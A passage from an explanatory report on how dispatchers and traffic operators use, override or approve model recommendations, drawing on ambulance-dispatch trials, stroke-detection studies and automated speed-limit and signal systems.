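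Staff seem to have tried to get round the randomisation. A dispatcher who saw no mark could press the button again in the hope of getting one. The researchers expected this and programmed the computer to give the same patients the same arm each time, but adding another patient to the list made it randomise again. They excluded 350 of the 1,845 randomisations, 200 of them from the control arm, mostly because no ambulance had left before the same patients were compared again. Even before any exclusions, the intervention arm had 969 situations and the control arm 876, and a fair coin gives a split that uneven only about 3% of the time.

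If dispatchers pressed again mainly when the choice was hard, some hard cases dropped out of the control arm. The remaining choices would then look better than they should, and the trial would understate the benefit of the advice. Nobody knows which cases they repeated, but it is somewhat reassuring that patients in the two arms were similar in age and sex. The repeated presses are also a sign that staff wanted the advice, and there is no such sign from Copenhagen.

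Another 250 situations dropped out because a patient declined to take part after getting a letter about the study. These patients resembled those who stayed in.

An odd weakness is that the result's statistical significance can depend on how the researchers filled in missing measurements. Crews didn't record every vital sign, and even after the researchers added hospital records, between 3.7% and 4.8% of the values for each sign were missing. They filled the gaps by *multiple imputation*, in which a program guesses each missing value ten times from similar patients, with some randomness, and the analysis combines the ten results. The randomness depends on a starting number called the seed. Spangler and colleagues report that changing the seed can move the result from significant to non-significant and back. The published P value of .047 therefore deserves no more confidence than .053 would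 have. The researchers acknowledge this and ask readers not to treat the result as a plain yes or no.

The safety committee also checked how well the model's scores matched patients' NEWS, without looking at which arm the patients were in. These checks prompted the first of the two retrainings, in December 2021. The retrainings changed only the training data, but the trial tested three versions of a model that was being monitored and retrained. A centre that uses the score for four years without doing either can't count on the same result.

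The researchers found no evidence that staff followed the advice less as time went on. They estimated that the odds of staff following it fell by 2% each month (P = .07), which may well be noise. If the fall were real, the odds would have dropped by more than half over the whole trial.

Lee and colleagues rate the Swedish trial, the only positive one in the field, as having a high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns". Only one reviewer made these ratings, but the Swedish trial does seem the weaker of the two.

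### Why one changed behaviour and the other did not

Spangler and colleagues, like Blomberg and colleagues, attribute the Copenhagen result to staff who didn't comply with the warnings. Dispatchers did miss 22 cardiac arrests with a warning on the screen, but this explanation is incomplete, because the numbers suggest that they had reasons for not complying.

In the Copenhagen control group, the model flagged 2,661 calls. Only 32 of these were arrests in the main analysis that the dispatcher never recognised. If the computer had shown every warning, about one in 83 would have drawn attention to an arrest that the dispatcher was going to miss. The others were false alarms, or came on calls where the dispatcher recognised the arrest anyway or somebody had already started compressions. There were only about five warnings a day for the whole centre, so volume is an unlikely explanation, but a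 dispatcher who disagreed with a warning was nearly always right.

The two trials also asked for quite different things:

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Is this a cardiac arrest? | Which waiting patient goes first? |
| When the advice appeared | Unasked, in the middle of a call | When the dispatcher pressed a button |
| What the dispatcher already knew | What the caller had just said | The notes, and what the nurses remembered |
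| What bad advice could cause | An emergency response for someone who didn't need it | A longer wait for the sicker patient |
| Correct without advice | 90.5% | 62.5% |

The last row probably matters most. Copenhagen's dispatchers already recognised nearly all the arrests that the model could warn them about, whereas the Swedish dispatchers did only slightly better than chance at a task that is very hard over the telephone.

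The form of the advice probably mattered too. The Swedish dispatcher had to send the ambulance to somebody, so following the mark took no more effort than ignoring it, and even a wrong mark was not a false alarm. In Copenhagen, accepting a warning meant interrupting a conversation and sending a doctor. Dispatchers might have accepted a milder request more easily, such as to ask again how the patient is breathing, but nobody has tested that.

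The Swedish dispatcher also hadn't spoken to any of the patients. It is easier to follow advice about a patient on a list than about one a caller is describing over the phone.

The trials differ in all these ways, as well as in country, staff and training, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. A trial in a hospital emergency department does support the general point that accuracy isn't enough. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that a risk score predicted patients' outcomes well but changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients.

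The Copenhagen trial was too small to show whether the warnings had an effect. The dispatchers who saw them may have recognised a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed (2.6 of a possible 9.5 percentage points), or none.

### Is there a third trial?

These two seem to be the only randomised trials of a model's advice to dispatchers to have appeared by the autumn of 2026. Lee and colleagues searched until 8 August and found only these two. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, another review from 2026, mentions only the Copenhagen trial.

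*Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls* is a randomised trial with Danish dispatchers. It tested live video from the caller's phone, not advice from a model, but its design would also suit a trial of such advice. It compared two groups of ten dispatchers rather than two groups of calls, so no dispatcher could apply lessons from one group in the other. With so few dispatchers, however, two or three unusually good ones could skew the result.

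*Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (Fotland, Berge and colleagues, 2026) was a non-randomised feasibility study in Norway of software that makes recommendations to operators as they take notes. In Spain, Centro de Emergencias Sanitarias 061 Andalucía was recruiting in May 2026 for *Evaluation and Optimization of Telephone Triage Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a study of AI triage for time-critical illnesses. Its register entry gives a target of five million participants over 147 weeks.

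### Stroke may leave more room for help

Stroke looks like a better candidate for such advice than cardiac arrest, because dispatchers miss more strokes. *Emergency medical services dispatcher recognition of stroke* reviews studies in which dispatchers recognised between 17.9% and 83.0% of strokes. Treatment also depends on speed, since doctors can dissolve or remove a clot only if the patient reaches them in time.

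A Danish model that analysed call recordings identified 63.0% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for staff, according to *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*. Its positive predictive value was also higher, at 24.9% compared with 17.1%. The cardiac arrest model did not outperform staff on both measures, and a model that did would give them a much better reason to act on its alerts. But the researchers ran the stroke model on past calls, so no dispatcher used it, and experience in Copenhagen has shown that such results can lead to little improvement in practice.

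The Norwegian model from the Helse Bergen project combines the words of the call with the patient's medical history and prescriptions. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a cross-validation test of the model on 2,980 past calls. Sensitivity was 80.6%, specificity 79.6% and positive predictive value 54.1%.

The last figure would not survive in a real centre, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had deliberately included many strokes, which made up 23% of the calls. Bergen's centre takes about 56,000 emergency calls a year, and the study found 1,164 stroke patients over two years, so the real share is about 1%. At that rate the positive predictive value becomes

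(0.806 × 0.01) ÷ (0.806 × 0.01 + 0.204 × 0.99) ≈ 4%

That is 25 false alerts for every real stroke, or about 31 a day. The Copenhagen model produced about nine a day, including hidden ones, in a centre with more than twice as many calls. The Norwegian researchers haven't yet tuned the alert threshold, and a stricter one would cut false alerts but miss more strokes.

The most interesting test covered 14 strokes that Bergen's operators had missed. The model caught six of them from the call alone and nine when it also had the medical history. Fourteen patients are far too few for a conclusion, but a stroke trial would have to measure accurately what share of missed strokes the model catches, because an alert is useful mainly when the operator hasn't thought of stroke.

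Iversen and colleagues didn't compare the model with the operators on the full set of calls, because they had found that the usual way of scoring operators is unfair. Bergen's operators recognise 63.4% of strokes if researchers count only the code an operator selects, but 76.8% if they also read the operator's typed notes. A model with a sensitivity of 80.6% looks far better than the staff on the first count and only slightly better on the second. The team plans to score the operators by the second count before comparing them with the model.

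## When a dispatcher should follow the model and when to override it

Dispatchers in both trials could disagree with the model, and in Sweden they sent the ambulance to someone other than the marked patient about one time in five. An *override* is an operator's decision not to follow the model's recommendation. A centre that allows overrides needs some idea of when they help.

### Too much trust, too little, and too many alarms

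*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A dispatcher shows it if she sends the ambulance to the patient the model marked without asking the nurse, who has just heard that the other patient can no longer stand. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes measuring this bias by counting the cases in which a person changed a right answer to match wrong advice.

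*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to discount a model after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than the person. For example, a dispatcher sends an ambulance to a patient the model marked, finds out the patient has a cold, and ignores the model's marks for the rest of the month.

*Alarm fatigue* means responding less to alerts because so many have been false. Call-takers in Colorado's ski resorts came close to it after the iPhone 14 began dialling 911 whenever it detected a jolt like a car crash. The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* reports that Summit County's centre received 111 automatic crash alerts in November, 338 in December and 524 in January, many of them from skiers who had simply fallen over. Its two call-takers still checked every alert, but the interim director, Trina Dummer, said the calls were "kind of desensitizing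 us a little bit".

These problems need different remedies. Fewer false alerts would help the Colorado call-takers, while the dispatcher who has stopped trusting the marks needs to see the model's record over more than one patient. Dispatchers can also be right to ignore advice. Those in Copenhagen were nearly always right when they disagreed with a warning.

Automation bias can be severe even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but some later ones were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. *Clinicians’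 Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones.

No patient's care depended on the answers in either experiment, which may have affected the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own job. The largest recent test in a real workplace, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. Admissions officers at an American university saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random for each of 19,545 applications. The two models placed over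 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but applicants who happened to get the higher score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted. The officers clearly didn't defer to the score, but they may have ignored it altogether, which would be a loss if the score was useful.

### The condition under which overrides help

Whenever the dispatcher follows the model, the two of them are right exactly as often as the model is. When she overrides it, her accuracy replaces the model's. So

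team accuracy = model accuracy + *q*(*h* − *m*)

where *q* is the share of cases she overrides, and *h* and *m* are her accuracy and the model's *on those cases*. Overrides help only if *h* is greater than *m*.

In an invented example, a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. The dispatcher overrides it in ten cases where she is right seven times and the model would have been right three times. Together they are right in 80 + 7 − 3 = 84 cases. If she then overrides another 20, where she is right five times and the model would have been right 15 times, the total falls to 84 + 5 − 15 = 74, which is lower than the model's 80 without any overrides.

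The formula doesn't include the dispatcher's accuracy across all cases, so a dispatcher who is generally worse than the model can still improve on its decisions by overriding it in the right cases. If there are two patients and only one right answer, she should override only when she thinks the model is more likely wrong than right. A 40% chance that the mark is wrong is a reason to ask the nurse another question, but if there is no time, she should follow the mark.

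The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which suits the Swedish queue better than cardiac arrest. Suppose a Copenhagen dispatcher, after listening to the caller, thinks there is a 2% chance that a warning is right. The warning is probably wrong, but sending the full response is still the better choice if missing an arrest is more than 49 times as bad as a needless response (0.98 ÷ 0.02).

People often misjudge when to follow a model and when to override it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on which one that was. In one set of experiments the paper describes, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy,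 the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%, so the overrides lowered accuracy by four points compared with the AI alone. For identifying birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, so the overrides raised accuracy by 17 points compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

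### What the Swedish overrides cost

The Swedish trial looks more like the hotel reviews than the birds. Spangler and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every mark, the ambulance would have gone first to the patient with the highest NEWS, the vital-signs score, in 72.2% of situations. The actual figure was 68.3%. Dispatchers followed the mark 80.9% of the time, so *q* is 19.1%, and

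68.3% = 72.2% + 19.1% × (*h* − *m*), which gives *h* − *m* ≈ −20 percentage points

Dispatchers overrode the model in about 126 situations, and the model's choice would have been right in about 26 more of those than theirs was. If each override was a choice between two patients with different scores, the dispatchers were right 40% of the time and the model 60%, so choosing at random would have been more accurate than overriding.

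The control arm also suggests that dispatchers weren't good at choosing when to disagree with the model. Without the mark, they disagreed with the model in 46% of situations and were right in 62.5% of all situations. If the model was as accurate in that arm as in the other, the formula puts it about 21 percentage points ahead of the dispatchers on those disagreements. Dispatchers who saw the mark disagreed less than half as often, but their remaining disagreements seem to have been about as poor as those made without it.

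This result is tentative because Spangler and colleagues hadn't planned the calculation before the trial and because it rests on few overrides. The true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 points, by a rough estimate that ignores ties and missing measurements.

NEWS is also only one measure of need. Compared with the dispatchers, the model favoured patients with breathing difficulties, patients with infection or fever, and elderly people with general complaints. NEWS includes breathing rate, oxygen level and temperature, so at least the first two groups tend to score highly. A man in severe pain from a kidney stone may have nearly normal vital signs, and a dispatcher who sent him the ambulance first would probably be wrong by NEWS.

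The most important reason is that the trial excluded the cases where an override is easiest to defend. Dispatchers were told to leave out any situation in which the choice depended on where the patients were, on a patient being outdoors in the cold, or on healthcare staff already being with one of them. The remaining disagreements were mostly about how ill somebody was. The 20-point gap is therefore evidence against overriding on that kind of judgement, but it provides very little evidence about overriding because a patient is outdoors in the cold.

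### Red marks and orange marks

Swedish dispatchers followed 81.7% of the red marks, which meant high confidence, and 80.3% of the orange ones, a difference small enough to be chance. But the red marks were more reliable. If dispatchers had followed every mark, they would have been right in 78.5% of the red situations and 67.4% of the orange ones.

Spangler and colleagues also calculated the result of using the model's choice for red marks and the dispatchers' actual choice for orange ones. This gave 71.8%, only 0.4 points below following every mark. Overriding red marks therefore accounted for about 3.5 of the 3.9 points lost to overrides. If the result holds up elsewhere, a dispatcher can use her own judgement on an orange mark with almost no loss, but should have a definite reason to override a red one.

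The trial doesn't show why the colours made so little difference. Perhaps dispatchers couldn't tell how much better the red marks were, since even the researchers needed the patients' later measurements to work it out. Telling a dispatcher that marks like this are right about four times in five would be more useful than showing her a colour. It might not change her behaviour either, because Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence.

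### Facts that the model does not have

Dispatchers sometimes have information that the model lacks, which is the usual argument for letting them override it. The best-documented case comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how the county gave them a risk score based on hundreds of items from public records. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services. The workers could look up the correct records themselves, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

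The workers had the caller's account, which wasn't in the score, and they could check the score's inputs against the source. A Swedish dispatcher who knows that a nurse is already with one of the patients is in a similar position.

People don't always use extra information well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. For a dispatcher, a striking event might be a caller screaming about a minor injury.

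A dispatcher who wants to override the model should be able to name a fact that was missing from the model's inputs and that would change the answer. For example, a patient's daughter might ring back after the model has calculated its score to say that he is now confused. A patient's heart failure may not qualify, because the Swedish model has 2,367 inputs, including words from the nurses' typed notes, and the score may already reflect it.

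It is harder to say whether a dispatcher should override the model because of a patient's tone of voice. The Swedish model gets no audio, so a nurse who heard a patient gasping between words has information the model lacks. But before every decision, the Swedish dispatchers talked to the nurses who had taken the calls, and their overrides still did worse than the model. Impressions from a call probably help in some cases and mislead in others, and the trial results can't show which cases are which.

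### Can explanations help?

Copenhagen's model never showed why it suspected a cardiac arrest. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) suggests this could have been an important reason why dispatchers ignored it, but notes that nobody has studied their reasons. Dispatchers who can see why a warning appeared could in principle dismiss the false ones quickly and take the others seriously.

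Experiments give this idea little support. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's advice. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement is also a poor measure of success, because a good explanation should make people agree more when the AI is right and less when it is wrong.

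A useful explanation during a call would have to be very short and give the call-taker something to check. "Caller said 'snoring': ask about breathing" might work, but a chart of the model's most influential words would not. The Welsh critical care staff told Wilson and colleagues that they would want to see the intermediate steps they would have gone through themselves. That is reasonable for a decision that takes several minutes, but checking those steps would take too long in a cardiac arrest.

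### Before or after the dispatcher decides

A centre can also ask the dispatcher for her own choice before showing her the model's. Studies reviewed in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that this makes people less likely to accept advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. In the formula, that raises *q* without necessarily improving *h* − *m*. It could easily have done harm in Sweden, where the average override made things worse.

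If the centre asked the dispatcher for her choice before showing her the model's recommendation, it would learn what she would have done alone. Doing this on, say, one occasion in ten would avoid slowing every decision.

A recommendation may arrive after the person has already decided. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 emergency clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children. Each case had a recorded handover of about 90 seconds, after which the clinicians had 30 seconds to finish. In some cases a screen summarised the findings as they came in and then recommended whether to give blood or call for brain surgery. The clinicians' odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support. But in a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, they had answered and moved on before it appeared. They switched from a wrong answer to a right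 one after a correct recommendation in only 15 of 306 decisions, so changes of mind explain little of the gain. The summary may have contributed to the gain, although on its own it made no significant difference.

The late recommendations also did little harm. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians switched to a wrong answer in only two of 102 decisions. Showing advice earlier gives it more influence, whether it is right or wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a wrong prediction at the start were less likely to adjust far enough away from it when they had less time. In another, people under time pressure decided faster when advice came before their first decision than when it came afterwards, and were about as accurate. Neither experiment used experts, so they are weak evidence about dispatchers. In the Swedish trial, the mark appeared before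 the dispatcher spoke to the nurses, which left time to question it. That seems a sensible compromise when the patients can wait a minute or two.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Choosing the unmarked patient should therefore take no more clicks than choosing the marked one. A box for the reason is still useful, but the dispatcher can fill it in after the ambulance has left.

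### Telling dispatchers how it turned out

Using practice and feedback to teach people when to rely on an AI is promising but has rarely been tested. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

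Feedback seemed to matter most alongside explanations. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so something else about those ten papers could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues say experiments are needed to settle this, and warn that late or noisy feedback can prevent learning.

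If dispatchers get any feedback, it is usually of that kind. Accuracy in the Swedish control arm didn't improve over nearly four years, so dispatchers don't seem to have learned from the marks they saw on other occasions. The published description of the trial includes no step for telling them which patient was sicker, although the crews' measurements would usually have shown it.

A centre could send dispatchers those results, but individual reports would be nearly useless. The trial recorded fewer than three overrides a month across all its dispatchers, so each dispatcher would wait years for a meaningful score. Pooled results would be more reliable and could show, for instance, that overrides made for a named reason had turned out well and the others badly.

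Practising on past cases would be quicker. A trainer could show a dispatcher 30 pairs of past patients with the model's marks, ask her to choose between the patients in each pair, and then tell her who was sicker. She would see that marks of both colours are sometimes wrong, and learn how often her own reasons for overriding them were good. A centre already has the records for this, and no patient has to wait while she learns.

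## Operators and automatic control in road traffic

The Swedish dispatchers had a minute or two to question a mark before an ambulance left. A speed sign over a motorway may need a new limit every 30 seconds, while a plan for diverting traffic round a crash can usually wait a few minutes, and a traffic signal can keep the same timetable for months. A rough sum shows whether people have time to approve each decision:

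operators needed = decisions per hour × seconds to check each one ÷ 3,600

Interstate 24 near Nashville has 67 speed signs, and software chooses a limit for each one every 30 seconds, or 8,040 decisions an hour. If each check took five seconds, approving every decision would occupy about 11 operators full time. Operators could check only the changed limits, but those are the urgent ones because drivers are already approaching a queue of traffic.

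| Decision | Pace | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits on Interstate 24 | Every 30 seconds | Nobody approves each limit; engineers and the state approve the rules and every new version of the software |
| Diversion plan after a crash | Minutes | An operator at each agency, for that agency's part |
| Timetable of a traffic signal | Months | The city's traffic engineers |

### Speed limits on Interstate 24

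On a 17-mile stretch of road between Nashville and Murfreesboro, overhead signs about every half mile show the speed limit. When traffic ahead slows, the signs lower the limit in steps, from 70 miles an hour to as low as 30, before drivers reach the queue. A model has chosen the limits since 8 March 2024, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*. They trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and learns from the score each one receives.

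The model uses five numbers to set each sign's speed limit to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70. A radar sensor near the sign, usually just beyond it, provides the first two, which are the average speed of the traffic and the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor. The next two are the same readings for the sign that drivers pass just before this one. The fifth is the limit just chosen for the next sign ahead, so the model has to set the signs in order, starting with the last one that drivers reach.

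In training, the score for each choice was a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × adaptability + *w*₂ × safety + *w*₃ × mobility

The first term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The second rewards a smooth series of lower limits before the queue, and the third rewards high limits when the road is clear. The model trained on a simulated seven-mile road with eight signs and a busy slip road that caused a jam. Zhang and colleagues assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, though those drivers also slow the ones behind them.

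### Rules in place of approval

Four fixed rules limit what the signs can show.

| Rule | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No steep drops | The model can't choose a limit more than 10 above the next sign's | The next sign shows 40, so the choice is 30, 40 or 50 |
| Match the traffic | If the model picks 30, or picks 70 on a busy road, the software uses the measured speed, rounded up to the next ten | The model picks 30 but traffic is moving at 43, so the sign shows 50 |
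| Local maximum | No sign exceeds the limit for its stretch of road | The model picks 70 where the maximum is 55, so the sign shows 55 |
| No lone high sign | A sign that is higher than both its neighbours comes down | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

The first rule comes from the national manual on traffic signs. The second comes from the traffic control room, which wanted limits staff could easily explain to drivers, even though this ruled out some more sophisticated ways of breaking up jams. Operators can lower the maximum for roadworks or special events, and the state's traffic software checks the limits again before posting them. In the terms used earlier, this puts a human on the loop. EU rules on road-traffic AI also raise the separate question of whether this is enough human oversight in law.

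On signs with the normal maximum of 70, the rules left about 98% of the model's choices unchanged over six months. They replaced many more in heavy traffic, including about one in seven during the eastbound rush hour. The 98% figure is high in large part because it includes quiet hours, when almost any sensible software would show 70.

A high pass rate shows only that the rules allowed most of the model's choices. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a driver passes a sign showing 50 and meets traffic moving at under 10 miles an hour before the next sign. The sign should have shown 30, but showing 50 might not break any of the four rules. The rules also rely on the same radar as the model. If a faulty sensor reports a jam on an empty road, the model will probably pick 30, and that choice will pass the rule about matching the traffic.

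Someone also has to look after the rules. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same system, gives the fourth rule differently. In that version, a sign showing a higher limit than both its neighbours drops to the lower of the two, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 30, 50. The later paper doesn't explain the difference, which may be a deliberate change or a mistake in one of the papers. In this example, drivers would see a limit of 30 for half a mile under one version and 50 under the other. A control room that relies on fixed rules should record who changes a rule and why, as it would for a change to the model.

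Fixed rules can reasonably replace approval here because there are only five possible actions, engineers can say in advance which ones are unacceptable, and the software can correct a bad choice 30 seconds later. Such rules are harder to write for choosing an ambulance, where the worst choice may be a free, fully equipped vehicle that is the last one on that side of the city. A rule against sending it could sometimes leave a patient without help.

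### How the team tested it

The researchers first ran the model on a simulated copy of the whole westbound road, with 34 signs, several jams and different levels of driver obedience. From January 2024 until the launch, it ran on live radar data without controlling any signs, in effect a silent trial. Each new version now spends about a month in a similar trial at Vanderbilt University. The state then connects it to the current traffic software and works through a checklist before letting it control the signs. A copy at Vanderbilt runs alongside the live version to help engineers spot faults. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through these steps.

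A silent trial provides weaker evidence on a road than in a hospital, because speed signs are meant to change the traffic that the model measures. During the trial, drivers were responding to limits set by the older software.

The team started with a simulator partly because the radar and signs arrived late, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026), a summary of the lessons, advises other road agencies to get their sensors working reliably before they develop a model. The state's report also describes the system as now learning from real conditions. If the live model were retraining itself, the month of testing would apply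 only to an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues instead describe a model trained in simulation and refined by engineers in numbered releases. Such a model is easier to test, and their account seems more reliable.

The results depended heavily on the instrument used to measure traffic speed. When traffic just ahead was moving at under 30, the model's signs showed 30 in 98.0% of cases according to the radar that the model itself uses, but in 88.6% according to a separate network of 276 cameras along four miles of the road. The older software, which follows hand-written rules, scored 74.4% on the cameras. Both gave very few false warnings (1.6% and 1.7%). The comparison covers 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, when the older software was running in the background.

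The model also responded faster than the older software. The researchers marked 546 unusual jams by hand, such as those caused by crashes. On average, the model responded less than a minute after a jam began, and the older software took just over two minutes. The control room's records of such incidents began more than nine minutes after the jam did, though staff may have known about some of them before logging them. Operators don't approve the speed limits, but some now use the signs as an alarm and check the cameras when a limit drops at an odd time or place. One operator told the state's evaluators that staff often spot problems this way before the police get a call.

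### Did crashes fall?

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the signs reduced the crash rate by 26%, but the figures in the paper don't really support that.

| Crashes per month | Year before the signs | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| While signs were showing reduced limits (or would have been) | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| While they weren't | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

Crashes in the first row fell by 14% and those in the second rose by 12%, and the 26% seems to be the sum of the two changes. Total crashes hardly changed, while traffic grew by 6.6%. For the year before, the researchers had to work out from old radar data when the signs would have been active, so a small error could move crashes from one row to the other. The year after began in June 2023, nine months before the learned model took over, so most of it reflects the older software. The U.S. Department of Transportation's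 *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) nevertheless credits the deployment with a 14% reduction in crashes.

The state's own evaluation covers the learned model separately. From March to December 2024 there were 16% fewer crashes than in the same months of 2021 and 2022, and 23% fewer rear-end collisions, the kind that queue warnings should prevent. Serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 and fatal crashes fell from 9 to 8, but these differences are far too small to interpret. The report also estimates that the cost of crashes was 14% higher, which is hard to reconcile with there being 245 fewer crashes.

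The best evidence is probably a comparison with two nearby interstates. After the I-24 project went live, yearly crashes were 13% higher than before on those two roads and 2% lower on I-24, which suggests that something on I-24 helped. But the state had also added lane-control signs, cameras and emergency pull-offs, and it chose not to switch anything off for a test because it didn't want to deprive drivers of the benefits. It could have alternated the old and new software week by week and kept the signs working throughout.

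The Tennessee Department of Transportation's undated project page, *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, describes the team as managing the corridor and working to launch the part of the project that covers the parallel roads.

### Diversion plans

The software on I-24 can also recommend new signal timings on those parallel roads when a crash closes the interstate. It doesn't change the signals itself. An operator told the evaluators that the software emails the towns, which must confirm before the new timings take effect. Construction delays kept this function out of the evaluation.

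Two other American cities, Dallas and San Diego, tried such plans much earlier. They began deploying their systems in spring 2013, according to *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Sites*, so this account may not describe either control room today. The National Academies' *Documentation for Integrated Corridor Management Deployments* reports that the agencies in Dallas approved a set of response plans in advance. San Diego's software could combine signal timings, ramp controls and sign messages in well over a million ways, but it considered far fewer plans.

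The Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* explains how a system like San Diego's produces a plan. A rules engine takes in the incident's location and severity, current traffic, and what each agency can or will do. It suggests several plans and compares them with doing nothing. A simulation may then predict how each plan would affect traffic. Operators receive a ranked list, and each can approve or decline their own agency's part. Caltrans, California's transport department, describes a similar purpose for its project in Los Angeles County, where software recommends courses of action to the people who manage the roads (*I-210 Connected Corridors Pilot Project*).

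Operators rarely decline a proposed diversion, but they can have good reasons to, such as a burst water main on the route or children leaving a school there. The software doesn't have this information, but it can have rules for problems that recur. San Diego's agencies, for example, worried about sending traffic past schools at the start and end of the day, and a rule can cover that. A burst main doesn't follow a schedule, so avoiding it still depends on a person who knows about it.

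Approval also settles who is responsible. A diversion moves a state's traffic onto a town's streets, and the town may reasonably want a say, even if the plan is right. But every confirmation takes time. The Federal Highway Administration lists faster approval among the improvements that regions want, and describes the ultimate goal as a system that carries out plans by itself. For now, it says, agencies should probably concentrate on human-led approaches, because heavily automated ones need more testing.

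A plan has to stay the same long enough for an operator to judge it. Tennessee's report warns about *oscillation*, in which the software sends drivers to a clear road, the road fills up, and the software sends them back. The cycle can take less than two minutes. An earlier system on Long Island oscillated so badly that engineers had to fix it before anyone could evaluate it. An operator can't meaningfully approve advice that reverses every two minutes. Designers can prevent this by making the software keep each plan for a minimum time, or until traffic has had time to respond.

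The evidence on how Tennessee's operators use the system's suggestions is thin. The state invited five staff members to interviews, and four took part. They were pleased, and one gave the suggestions five out of five. They said the system usually proposes what they expect, and the report infers from this that staff rarely change or ignore its suggestions. It doesn't give the number of suggestions that staff accepted, changed or ignored, although these would be simple to log.

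### Signal timetables

Google's Green Light works at the slowest of the three paces. The system uses Google's mapping data to work out a junction's current signal timings and typical traffic, then looks for small improvements, according to Google Research's *Green Light*. The city's engineers review each recommendation and can put an approved one into effect in as little as five minutes. Seattle's first changes were ten-second adjustments at two junctions, GeekWire reported in 2023.

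Because nothing is urgent, engineers can check whether the software's goal matches theirs, and in Manchester it often didn't. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that Green Light's only aim was to reduce the number of times cars stop, while Manchester's engineers had set many signals to favour buses or to keep commuters off certain roads, so they often ignored its recommendations. Manchester's transport authority also praised Green Light for finding opportunities that the authority had been unable to see, in a statement quoted in Google's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI*. Both can be true because the city has 2,400 sets of signals, and even a poor recommendation may point an engineer to a junction that nobody has looked at for years.

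A slow pace also lets engineers try a change, measure its effect and undo it. Google says engineers can see results within weeks. Seattle reversed one change because it brought no net benefit.

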